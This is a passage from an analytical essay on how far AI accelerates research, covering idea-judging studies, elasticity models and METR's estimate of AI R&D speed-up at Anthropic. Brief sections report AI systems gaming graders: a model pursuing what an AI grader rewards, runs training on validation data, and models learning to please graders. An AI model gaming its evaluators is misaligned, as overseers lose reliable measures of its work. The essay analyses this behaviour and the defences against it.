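| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores for the AI ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended with lower average scores, but with only 43 projects that difference could be due to chance. Before the projects were carried out, reviewers often assumed that a method would succeed, whereas afterwards they could see weak results, missing comparisons and high computing costs. The researchers had also replaced studies with human raters in six of the AI proposals with automatic scoring, to save time and money. Leaving out those six did not change the conclusion.

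The same data give a rough estimate of r. The correlation between overall scores before and after the work was −0.09 for AI ideas and 0.16 for human ones. For excitement scores on AI ideas, it was −0.32. With 24 AI projects, a measured correlation of −0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.5 to 0.3. The final reviews were also imperfect measures of quality, which pushes the measured correlation towards zero. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is far behind current models, so the study is weak evidence about the ideas AI produces now. But the judges were human experts, whose ability to predict results has presumably changed much less.

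In other studies, a judge sees two ideas and says which is better. Under the assumptions above, the share of correct answers for randomly chosen pairs is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, so an accuracy of 60% corresponds to r of about 0.31, and 77% to about 0.75.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests judgment of AI safety research using pairs of proposals. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, which ten AI safety researchers scored from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing them with a partner. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher was strongly confident after discussion and scored the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers would agree with these choices an estimated 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The other models did no better than chance,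 even though two of them, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the strongest on general tests of AI agents.

The 77% figure is for the clearest cases. Across all pairs, researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time before any discussion. Discussion alone did not raise this rate. Afterwards, only strongly confident judgments showed clear agreement, at 68%. If two researchers have the same r and independent errors, their scores correlate at r², so 53% agreement implies an r of about 0.3 for each. Baig and colleagues traced 17% of the disagreements to one person misreading a proposal, which more careful reading could fix. Another 23% came from different expectations about what would work, and 21% from different views on how to weigh importance, tractability and novelty.

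Some of the models' errors came from a tendency to choose the proposal that answered a question more directly, although their instructions told them not to focus on this. This happened in the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question, and hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. Fable 5 chose correctly in 69% of the other 74 pairs, which implies that it got only about four of the 18 right. A LessWrong commenter on the *TASTE* post objected that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and that Fable 5 had done little reasoning and could not search the web. Both the researchers and the model might do better with more time and information. The test also measures agreement with the researchers, so a model with better judgment than theirs would lose points wherever they were wrong.

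Models seem to be better at designing a study than at choosing what to study. In *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (2026), Hall and Myers compared AI proposals with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to pick better questions. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), Zhong, Xu and colleagues gave six models the research literature up to 2025 and compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers published in 2026. The proposals matched the broad directions of that research but were much further from its concrete approaches. Researchers sometimes publish weak ideas and overlook good ones, so part of this gap may reflect different taste rather than poor judgment.

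### When checking is cheap

The selection formula assumes that a group tests only one idea. If the group can test several, its judge only has to get a good one onto the shortlist. The next table gives the approximate value of the best idea found when a group starts with 10,000 ideas, tests those with the highest scores, and learns the true value of each one.

| Ideas tested, out of 10,000 | r = 0.3 | r = 0.6 |
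|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 3.7 |
| 1,000 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 3.9 |

Doubling r nearly doubles the result when the group runs one test, but adds about 5% when it runs 1,000. If the group tests every idea, judgment makes no difference. Ten tests with poor judgment give a slightly better result than one test with good judgment.

In mathematics, AI agents can test almost every proof they attempt, because a *proof checker*, a program that checks each step of a formally written proof, costs so little to run. A clinical trial can take years, cost millions of dollars and expose patients to harm. A company with 10,000 candidate drugs has to reject nearly all of them without a trial, so it depends heavily on the predictive validity of its cheaper tests. Mathematics still requires some judgment, because a proof checker cannot determine whether a theorem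 is worth proving or whether the formal statement means what the mathematician intended.

Many fields fall between these two cases because they have a cheap test that partly predicts the result of an expensive one. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI system of the same name that tries to improve on methods from published AI papers. The system ranks its ideas by novelty, tries the highest-ranked on a small part of the data, and runs the full experiment only for those that beat the published method in that small test. It improved on 86 of 107 papers, with an average gain of 25%. The small experiments probably contributed more to this than the novelty ranking. In Si and colleagues' data, the novelty scores that experts gave ideas before they were tried did not even predict the novelty scores that other experts gave afterward.

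### Training judgment on results

Researchers often call the ability to choose good problems and experiments *research taste*. In *Does AI speed up research?*, Iyer considers it the main limit on how much AI can speed up research. One reply is that taste can be learned like other skills, provided the learner makes many choices and soon sees the result of each.

There is good evidence for this in AI research. For *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs of ideas for which the better performer was known, and gave it a tool for searching papers. It picked the better idea in 77% of 1,585 newer pairs, while models without this training did no better than chance. On a subset about language processing, the trained system was right 64% of the time, and human experts were right 49% of the time. Its accuracy on unpublished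 ideas was also 64%, which corresponds to a correlation (r) of about 0.4. This figure is more realistic than 77% for choosing among new ideas, since published papers leave out most failures.

Models can predict results in some other sciences too. Luo and colleagues (2024) gave models and neuroscientists two versions of a paper's abstract, one with the real result and one with an altered result. The models identified the real one 81% of the time and the neuroscientists 63%. But in each case someone had already chosen the question and designed the study.

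In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments when they can learn from each result. They wrote eight AI research problems and kept them private so that no model could have seen the solutions. For each problem, a model described an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it, and the model read the results before proposing the next. The model could use up to 40 hours on one graphics processor per problem. Human experts worked under the same conditions with the same coding agent, and the best human attempt on each problem became the baseline.

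Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning that it needed less than half the computing time to reach a comparable score. Each run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, while their final scores have doubled about every 15 months. Most of the recent progress has therefore been in reaching similar results sooner.

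Jaffe and Sherburn chose problems for their quick feedback and easily checked answers. Judgment learned on such problems may not carry over to others. The safety proposals had no results to check against, only researchers' preferences, and Fable 5 was the only model that did better than chance on them.

Some fields also produce far more results to train on than others. A group that runs 1,000 short experiments a week gets about 50,000 results a year, while a company might complete only ten clinical trials in that time. Iyer adds that training environments for choosing research directions are hard to build because nobody can rerun the history of technology to see where another choice would have led.

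A field with few results cannot accurately measure how well its judges score ideas. To estimate r, a group has to test ideas from its whole list, including some with low scores, because the correlation usually looks weaker than it is when only the top-scoring ideas are tested. If r is about 0.3, the group needs to test roughly 320 ideas to measure it to within 0.1.

### Overloaded reviewers and gamed scores

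More ideas can lead to worse choices if reviewers don't get more time to read them. Suppose reviewers read 100 proposals carefully, with r = 0.6, and later have to skim 10,000, with r = 0.3. The expected value of the proposal they pick falls from 1.50 to 1.16, even though the best proposal in the larger pile is probably much better than the best in the smaller one.

Bergstrom and Gross describe a "peer-review meltdown cycle", which Iyer summarises. Extra submissions exhaust reviewers, their reviews become less accurate, and researchers with weak papers then have more reason to submit them to good journals. Researchers published around 3.4 million papers in 2025, and peer review now takes more than 100 days on average. AI tools that check a paper's mathematics and citations can save reviewers time, but the overload will continue if extra submissions take more time to review than the tools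 save.

Longer waits and more refusals to review are early signs of overload, but they don't show that decisions have become worse. To check, an editor or funder can send a random sample of submissions to two separate groups of reviewers each year. If the groups agree less often over time, r has probably fallen.

Scores can also mislead when the AI system producing the ideas learns what the judge rewards. The selection formula assumes that r is the same at the top of the list as in the middle. But a system that searches for high scores will find ideas the judge overrates as well as good ones, and the overrated ideas will collect at the top. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted.

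Hidden tests and audits make gaming harder. In TasteVal, Jaffe and Sherburn showed models their scores on one set of data but ranked them on a hidden set. An AI auditor also checked every run for cheating, and people confirmed each case it flagged. It found no cheating in the final submissions of the current frontier models. Among other submissions, the most common violation was training on data meant only for checking progress. ScientistTwo is more exposed to gaming because it revises each paper in response to an automated reviewer. Nam and colleagues report that its papers outscored accepted conference papers, but those scores also came from automated reviewers, so its measured gains over published methods are stronger evidence.

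The clearest sign of gaming is that scores keep rising while test results do not. A group that knows its r can check for this earlier. Ideas that score three standard deviations above average should be worth 3r on average, or 0.9 if r = 0.3. If these ideas average only 0.2 while ideas in the middle of the list do as well as predicted, the group should stop trusting its highest scores.

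## Estimating the overall speed-up: AI research as a worked example

Researchers still have to test the ideas they choose, so an estimate of the overall speed-up needs a rule for combining experiments with *research labour*, the thinking, coding and other work of human or AI researchers. AI research is a convenient example because most of its experiments use a single resource, *experiment compute*, which is the computing power used to test ideas rather than to train a final model.

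### Combining labour and experiments

Economists call such a rule a production function. One of the simplest is the *Cobb-Douglas* function, in which 10% more of one input always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce the other input is. Let W be research labour and X experiment compute, each as a multiple of what the field would have had without AI. The speed-up R is then

R = W^a · X^(1 − a)

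The weight a, between 0 and 1, measures how much labour matters. Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research suggests 0.55, which leaves 0.45 for experiment compute. At those weights, 10% more labour speeds up progress by about 5%.

The units of W matter because a fourfold labour speed-up is worth more than four times as many staff. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a fourfold labour speed-up as one where the company would be equally happy to give up its AI tools if its technical staff could instead work four hours for every hour that passes. Parallel work has diminishing returns, so with a duplication exponent L of 0.5, the company would need 16 times as many staff to match that speed-up.

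If AI raises labour tenfold and experiment compute stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 10^0.55, or about 3.5. If labour's weight were 0.4 instead of 0.55, the factor would be about 2.5, and if it were 0.7, the factor would be about 5.0.

Cobb-Douglas has an implausible feature. With enough labour, R can reach any value, even if nobody adds a single chip. The *constant elasticity of substitution* (CES) function removes this by adding a second number, the *elasticity of substitution* σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other:

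R = [a · W^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a) · X^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

As σ approaches 1, this becomes Cobb-Douglas. With σ near zero, the scarcer input sets the pace. With σ = 0.5 the exponents all equal −1 and the formula simplifies to

R = 1 / (a/W + (1 − a)/X)

Ten times the labour with unchanged compute now gives R = 1/(0.055 + 0.45), or about 2.0. However much labour the company adds, R can't exceed 1/0.45, or about 2.2. (This is Amdahl's law with f = 0.55.) The next table keeps the labour weight at 0.55 and experiment compute unchanged.

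| Elasticity (σ) | Labour × 10 | Labour × 100 | Labour × 1,000 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.8 | 3.0 | 6.6 | 11 | 24 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 3.5 | 13 | 45 | none |
| 2 | 4.8 | 35 | 318 | none |

If σ is 0.5, increasing labour from tenfold to thousandfold adds only 12% to the speed-up. If labour has risen a thousandfold, increasing σ from 0.5 to 1 multiplies the speed-up by 20. Someone forecasting the effect of millions of AI researchers should therefore spend more effort on estimating σ than on counting the researchers.

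### Estimates of the elasticity

Researchers can't estimate σ from small changes in labour, because the resulting speed-up varies too little with σ. Doubling labour gives a speed-up of 1.38 with σ = 0.5, 1.46 with Cobb-Douglas and 1.51 with σ = 2, and the noise in any real record would hide these differences.

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024. They inferred it from how companies respond to prices. If computing power becomes half as expensive relative to researchers, a company with σ = 2 will use four times as much of it per researcher, while a company with σ = 0.5 will use only 1.4 times as much. Their first analysis put σ at about 2.6, which would mean that labour can replace most computing power. The second allowed for experiments having to grow along with the largest models,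 so that a given amount of computing power supports fewer useful experiments. This version put σ close to zero, which would mean that labour can replace almost none of the computing power.

The data are also poor. AI companies got some of their computing power through partnerships, such as Amazon's $4 billion investment in Anthropic, so they may not have paid market prices. They pay staff largely in shares, whose value has risen greatly. σ may also have changed as the industry grew.

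Later work has not settled the number. In July 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, presented a new model of how AI could speed up AI research, with a commentary by Whitfill and the economist Tom Cunningham. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* describes wide disagreement among experts about whether a shortage of computing power would hold back AI research.

In a fairly simple experiment, a company could take research teams that already have, say, ten times their old amount of AI labour and double the experiment compute of a random half of them. With Greenblatt's weights, the extra compute should speed up those teams by 37% under Cobb-Douglas and by 80% if σ = 0.5.

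### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall speed-up comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the details. From August 12 to October 29, METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside Anthropic. METR held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

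The published measure of progress is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines results from many benchmarks. After October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models rose 1.9 times as fast as they had between March 2024 and then, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

That interval leaves out much of the uncertainty. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, explains that the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choice of models. Under other assumptions about how task difficulty varies, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR found that most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later rise look steeper.

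Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR considers two explanations. The index may have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case the true acceleration is smaller, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do. By contrast, adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

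Most of the METR team judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. They guessed, with much uncertainty, that AI caused about 80% of it. If so, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). Other causes probably mattered more in late 2025, and one Anthropic researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor.

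Readers can't check most of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. According to Bot Mutiny, the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. The public evidence alone would support anything from a slight speed-up to a nearly threefold one. To be confident in a figure near 2, readers have to trust METR, which acknowledged that it had an incentive to keep its access.

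Anthropic's private estimate is consistent with this. Its public August risk report said that AI was not yet doubling the speed of research. Brinsa reports that the private version had a central estimate just below 2, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its leading indicators.

All the published figures concern well-specified tasks, where a grader can tell whether a model succeeded. Nobody knows how far the same pace applies to open-ended work. When forecasting AI's ability to write software or prove theorems, it is reasonable to assume a current speed-up at Anthropic of 1.4 to 2. There is much less evidence for forecasting AI's ability to run a laboratory or a company.

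The estimate also matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which counts progress as "dramatically accelerated" if the overall rate is twice what it was, plausibly because of AI. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. A speed-up of 1.4 times would fall below it.

### From progress back to labour

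Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, also calculates how much AI would have to help researchers for overall progress to double.

Cotra first separates algorithms from training compute. A model's capabilities depend on how much compute it is trained with and how efficiently the algorithms use that compute, and researchers mainly improve the efficiency. Training compute kept growing at about its old rate, so for overall progress to become twice as fast, efficiency must have grown more than twice as fast as before. If efficiency accounted for a share s of past growth, it now has to grow 1 + 1/s times as fast. Her estimate of 2.5 to 3 times corresponds to a share of two-thirds to a half. Because METR's estimate is uncertain, she uses 2 to 3.

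The second step estimates how much more labour the speed-up in algorithmic progress would require. Cotra gives labour and experiment compute equal weight in a Cobb-Douglas function, so labour has to increase by the square of the speed-up, or 4 to 9 times. With Greenblatt's slightly higher weight for labour, it would have to increase 3.5 to 7.4 times.

The third step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the company needs ever more labour to keep up the new pace. Cotra thinks that after several months of this, the current labour speed-up may be about tenfold, though she also finds a much larger or smaller one plausible. She compares it to each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside, and doubts that any amount of hiring could have had the same effect.

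The first step is sensitive to s, the share of past growth that came from algorithms. If s was 80%, algorithms now need to improve only 2.25 times as fast as before. Greenblatt's weights then imply a labour speed-up of about 4.4 times, compared with 7.4 times if s was 50%, before any allowance for ideas becoming harder to find.

Even if the share is high, computing power for experiments can still limit how fast progress comes, because researchers need experiments to find better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reports that estimates of software progress depend on doubtful statistical assumptions, and that relaxing some of these could change the estimates by close to a factor of ten. So s is not much better known than σ.

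Cotra's second step depends heavily on σ. Suppose algorithms have to improve 2.5 times as fast, with a labour weight of 0.55 and unchanged experiment compute. Under Cobb-Douglas (σ = 1), this requires 5.3 times as much labour, and with σ = 0.6 it requires about 14 times as much. With σ = 0.5, no amount of labour would be enough, because adding labour can make algorithms improve at most 2.2 times as fast.

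### From code forward to progress

The same chain can start from researchers' output. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. In *Because 8 ≈ e², Anthropic's researcher uplift is plausibly >2x* (July 2026), METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimates what that increase implies for their total output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion.

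Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Cobb-Douglas, now applied to code and other work, then gives a labour speed-up of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result hardly changes if code and other work are harder or easier to substitute for each other. If researchers badly need both (an elasticity of 0.5), they would shift time away from coding as it became faster, so eightfold code output would mean that AI had sped up coding 23-fold. With more time for other work, their total output would still rise 2.75-fold. If the elasticity were 2, they would spend more time coding, each hour of coding would be only 4.8 times as productive, and total output would rise 2.9-fold.

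This elasticity measures how well two kinds of labour substitute for each other, not how well labour can replace experiment compute, so Kwa's result can't fill the gap that Whitfill and Wu left.

The larger problem is that eight times as much code may not be worth eight times as much. Anthropic itself says the figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for comparable tasks, with a wide margin of error. AI may also speed up low-stakes code the most. When Kwa adjusts for that, the labour speed-up falls to between 2.3 and 2.7, and when he also adjusts for wordier code, it falls to about 1.8 to 2.1. His central estimate is 2.5.

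The table extends the simple version of the calculation to capabilities. It uses a Cobb-Douglas function with a labour weight of 0.55, keeps experiment compute on its old trend, and assumes that algorithms accounted for two-thirds of past growth in capabilities.

| Quantity, as a multiple of its old value | Taking all code at face value | Allowing for wordier code |
|---|---|---|
| Code per contributor | 8 | 4.4 |
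| Research labour | 2.8 | 2.1 |
| Pace of algorithmic progress | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Pace of capabilities progress | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Using lines of code to measure progress would give a speed-up of 8, whereas this calculation gives 1.3 to 1.5. Mistaking the labour speed-up for a research speed-up is a less obvious error, but it can still double the estimate. Kwa notes that research at Anthropic would reach twice its old pace only at a labour speed-up of about 3.5.

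The final figures are somewhat below METR's 1.9. Part of the gap arises because Kwa leaves out any help with thinking, planning or writing, and because models improved between the second quarter and October. Factors other than AI also contributed to the acceleration that METR measured. The two estimates are compatible, but each rests on enough free assumptions that their agreement is weak confirmation.

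Staff opinions are a third source of evidence, but a poor one. In informal Slack polls in October, which METR treated as very loose evidence, Anthropic employees said on average that their most capable internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. Cotra finds it striking that this is close to her tenfold estimate. But if labour really had risen twelvefold, capabilities progress would be 2.9 times as fast as before under the table's assumptions, without allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

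People are often wrong about how much AI helps them. Kwa cites METR's 2025 experiment, in which open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. The tools have improved greatly since, but the result is still a reason to distrust self-reports. Even an accurate report of speed can mislead. METR's May 2026 survey of AI use separates speed, the difference in how long tasks take, from value, which is how valuable researchers or their managers would find the work. A researcher who uses AI to build an elaborate chart in ten minutes instead of a day has worked much faster, but may have added little value if nobody would have made the chart without AI.

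Spending on AI is also an input. Patel reports that the heaviest AI users among OpenAI's researchers increased their use of internal coding agents from about $1,000 a day at the start of summer 2026 to more than $7,000 a day by the end of August. This spending reflects how much the researchers used the agents, and perhaps how useful they found them, but it doesn't measure how many discoveries followed.

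Industry revenue can appear to accelerate even when no individual company's growth is speeding up. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Over this period, OpenAI was growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. As Anthropic became a larger part of the total, the total's growth rate rose.

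### Whether experiment compute grew too

All these calculations assume that experiment compute stays on its old trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a sensible company would have raised it above that trend. If AI makes researchers K times as productive, each unit of experiment compute becomes more valuable because there are more ideas to test. In the Cobb-Douglas model, if the price of compute is constant, the company should also raise experiment compute K-fold. Progress then speeds up by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K.

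On a logarithmic scale, labour contributes 55% of that gain and compute 45%. If the two together explain the 80% of the acceleration that METR attributed to AI, labour accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%. This is how Tadepalli gets AI's share below half. METR's confident statement about computing power doesn't contradict this result, because it concerned training compute.

The result depends on the price assumption. If each doubling of experiment compute made the next unit 2.5 times as expensive, then by the same reasoning the company would only double its compute when its labour grew tenfold, and AI labour would account for about 81% of the joint gain. Some rise in cost is likely, because chips are in short supply and a company that runs more experiments may have to take computing power from training or from customers.

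The two shares are also useful for different questions. If Anthropic bought more experiment compute because AI had made it worth buying, then without AI it would have had neither the extra labour nor the extra compute. By that standard, all of the joint gain is due to AI. Tadepalli's split is more useful for predicting what would happen if a government restricted experiment compute but left AI tools alone. It is also more useful for estimating speed-ups in other fields, because a tenfold labour speed-up gives a tenfold research speed-up where experiments can expand to match, but 3.5-fold or less where they can't.

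This dispute affects what can be inferred about σ from METR's result. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that the doubling rules out some strong bottleneck views. On those views, computing power should have held progress back, but progress sped up about twofold even though only labour grew faster. With a labour weight of 0.55 and unchanged compute, a twofold speed-up in algorithmic research requires σ above about 0.46, and the 2.5-fold speed-up from Cotra's first step requires σ above about 0.53.

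If experiment compute did grow faster than usual, these limits no longer hold. With tenfold labour and only twice the usual experiment compute, algorithms could improve 2.6 times as fast even at σ = 0.25. Whether Davidson's argument works therefore depends on how much experiment compute Anthropic added, which outsiders don't know.

Davidson's claim is modest, because he thinks that on the most plausible bottleneck views, computing power was always going to become a limit later, after labour had risen much further, and METR's result can't exclude that. The table of elasticities shows why, since with σ = 0.8, tenfold labour gives 3.0, close to the 3.5 of Cobb-Douglas, but thousandfold labour gives only 11, compared with 45. Some algorithms may also work only in very large training runs, in which case researchers with unlimited time would still have to wait for more chips. *AI Is Speeding Up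 the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year, but Anthropic redacted the details.

### Tasks that AI does not do

So far we have treated labour as a single quantity, but AI is very good at some research tasks and can't yet do others. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models this difference by treating research as a large set of tasks that all contribute to progress. In the model, how fast a laboratory with a fixed budget can go depends on the share of tasks that machines perform, how productive they are at those tasks, and how far strength in one task can make up for weakness in another.

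In the model, a small improvement in AI speeds up progress in proportion to AI's share of research spending. If AI accounts for 20% of the budget, making it 10% more productive speeds up progress by about 2%. As AI improves further, that share falls, because the laboratory spends less on tasks that have become cheap and more on those that still need people. Suppose AI performs half of the tasks, at first at the same cost as people, and the elasticity between tasks is 0.5. If AI becomes 100 times as cost-effective, its share of spending falls from 50% to 9% and progress speeds up 3.3-fold. Even infinitely cost-effective AI would speed up progress only 4-fold.

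Widening the range of tasks that AI performs has a much larger effect. If AI performed 90% of the tasks instead of half, the ceiling on the speed-up would rise from 4 to 100. These ceilings are higher than the 2 and 10 given by Amdahl's law because the laboratory can move the money it saves to the remaining tasks. Where more money can't speed up a task, such as waiting for a long training run to finish, the lower ceilings are closer to the truth.

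A forecast for a field therefore needs a list of what AI can't do there. Patel cites Anthropic's estimate that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. That is the nearest published figure to the share of tasks in Jones's model, but humans may still help with the work Claude leads, and AI also speeds up much of the work it doesn't lead. The gaps may also be in the most important work. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though staff saw signs that this could change soon.

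Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies regularly publish the share of research that AI performs and how they allocate computing power. The research figures would help track Jones's share of tasks. The computing figures could settle much of the disagreement between Davidson and Tadepalli if they separated experiments from training.

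### Whether AI research resembles mathematics

How many research tasks AI can take over depends partly on whether it can check its own results. Patel argues that AI research is like the parts of mathematics where AI already excels. AI has advanced fastest on well-defined problems, where persistence and knowledge of many neighbouring areas help, but it has shown little ability to pose deep new questions. That is a serious gap in mathematics, because mathematicians want understanding more than a long list of settled conjectures. AI companies, however, mostly want to know which training method works better, so Patel thinks that working through thousands of well-defined questions would be far more useful in AI research than in mathematics.

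Cindy Wu objected that someone has to define "better" before AI can pursue it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI is turning vague goals into measures that a system can improve on without gaming them, which requires data and training environments that are hard to get right.

In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) replies that good measures already exist. In pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, researchers can measure how well the model predicts text it has never seen. Other measures, such as how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, don't depend on the training method. Patel adds that real advances tend to carry over to other tasks. For example, the transformer's inventors designed it for translation, but it can also generate images.

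Patel and Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, compared training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that better data explained more of the improvement in pre-training than better designs did. The main advances in data were better filtering and better ways to generate synthetic text, and AI researchers can work on both without expertise in other subjects. This supports Wu's view that much of the progress comes from data, but it also answers the part of her objection about who can do the work.

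Patel's case is strongest for pre-training, where one number measures most of what researchers want from it. His case is weaker for the later stages, when developers train a model to be a useful and honest assistant, because a human or AI grader often scores the model's answers, and the model can learn to please the grader. METR's evidence can't show whether Patel or Wu is right, because AECI covers only tasks for which somebody has already defined success.

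The comparison with mathematics also leaves out the cost of checking. Proof checkers cost almost nothing to run, but researchers have to train a model to test a training method. Patel puts the cost of the study with Han at tens of thousands of dollars of computing power, perhaps as much as $100,000, and experiments at the scale of a leading model cost far more. Even if AI could do every thinking task in AI research as well as it now proves theorems, the speed-up would still depend on how much computing power was available for experiments and to what extent better thinking could substitute for it.

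## How long a faster pace lasts

AI can speed up a field temporarily, by working through its backlog, or permanently. The two cases may look the same for the first few years but lead to very different amounts of total progress after ten.

### A burst or a lasting change

Suppose a field has 500 unsolved problems within reach, and its researchers solve 20 a year. If AI raises that to 250 a year, a speed-up of 12.5 times, the list will run out in two years instead of 25. After that, the field can solve problems only as fast as new ones become reachable, when people pose new questions or collect new data. The table leaves out problems that become reachable in the first two years.

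| Newly reachable problems per year, from year 3 | Speed-up from year 3 | Average speed-up over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 2.7 |
| 20 | 1 | 3.3 |
| 100 | 5 | 6.5 |
| 250 | 12.5 | 12.5 |

If only five new problems arise each year, the field solves fewer problems from year 3 on than it would have without AI, because it has already used up its stock of open problems.

Solutions can also raise new questions. If each adds an average of b reachable problems to the list, the list shrinks by 250 × (1 − b) a year. It lasts four years if b is 0.5 and ten years if b is 0.8, and it never runs out if b is 1.

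Researchers should be able to detect a burst from a field's records before the list of problems is empty. The cost per result rises as the easy problems are used up, although falling AI prices can hide this. To control for prices, researchers can run one fixed model each year on the problems people posed that year and see whether its success rate falls. They can ask experts to compare the importance of results from different years without showing them the dates. They can also count how many well-posed problems join and leave the list, because in a burst the number leaving rises but the number joining does not.

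Each new AI model may make more problems solvable, so a series of bursts of progress can look like a lasting increase in pace until AI stops improving.

Temporary accelerations can happen in AI research too. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call them "growth spurts" and expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others. If two processes each account for half the computation used in training, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, training as a whole becomes only 1.8 times as efficient. It cannot become more than twice as efficient unless the other process improves. Some processes also have limited room for improvement. For example, code that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

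Iyer describes an "apple-picking" model in which AI makes the easy improvements and then gets sharply diminishing returns. In March 2026, AI agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional work, but running an agent twice did not yield two weeks' worth.

### Why research gets harder

A field can slow down even if it never runs out of problems, because each advance may take more work than the last. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) found that doubling the density of computer chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reports that research productivity in chip development fell by about 6.8% a year, which halves it every ten years.

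The pattern extends beyond chips. According to Conversable Economist (2020), the number of researchers has multiplied while productivity growth has varied only a little. If research effort grows 4% a year and technology grows a steady 1.25%, as in the earlier example for the whole economy, growth per unit of effort halves about every 18 years.

One possible cause is what the economist Benjamin Jones calls the burden of knowledge. As knowledge accumulates, newcomers have more to learn before they can add to it, so they train for longer, specialise more narrowly and rely more on teams. AI could ease this burden, since a trained model can be copied without training it again. But people who check or apply the results still have to understand them, and some ideas may be harder to find no matter how much the searcher knows.

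Whether research productivity has fallen depends on how one measures ideas. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* objects that Bloom and colleagues treat exponential growth as the normal case. After about 25 doublings, chips are about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, so the next doubling adds about 32 million times as much density as the first did. Measured by density added per researcher, productivity has risen nearly two-million-fold. Percentage growth is the better measure if each doubling is worth about the same to users, which is plausible but hard to verify. Density also leaves out other things chip researchers work on, such as power consumption and defects.

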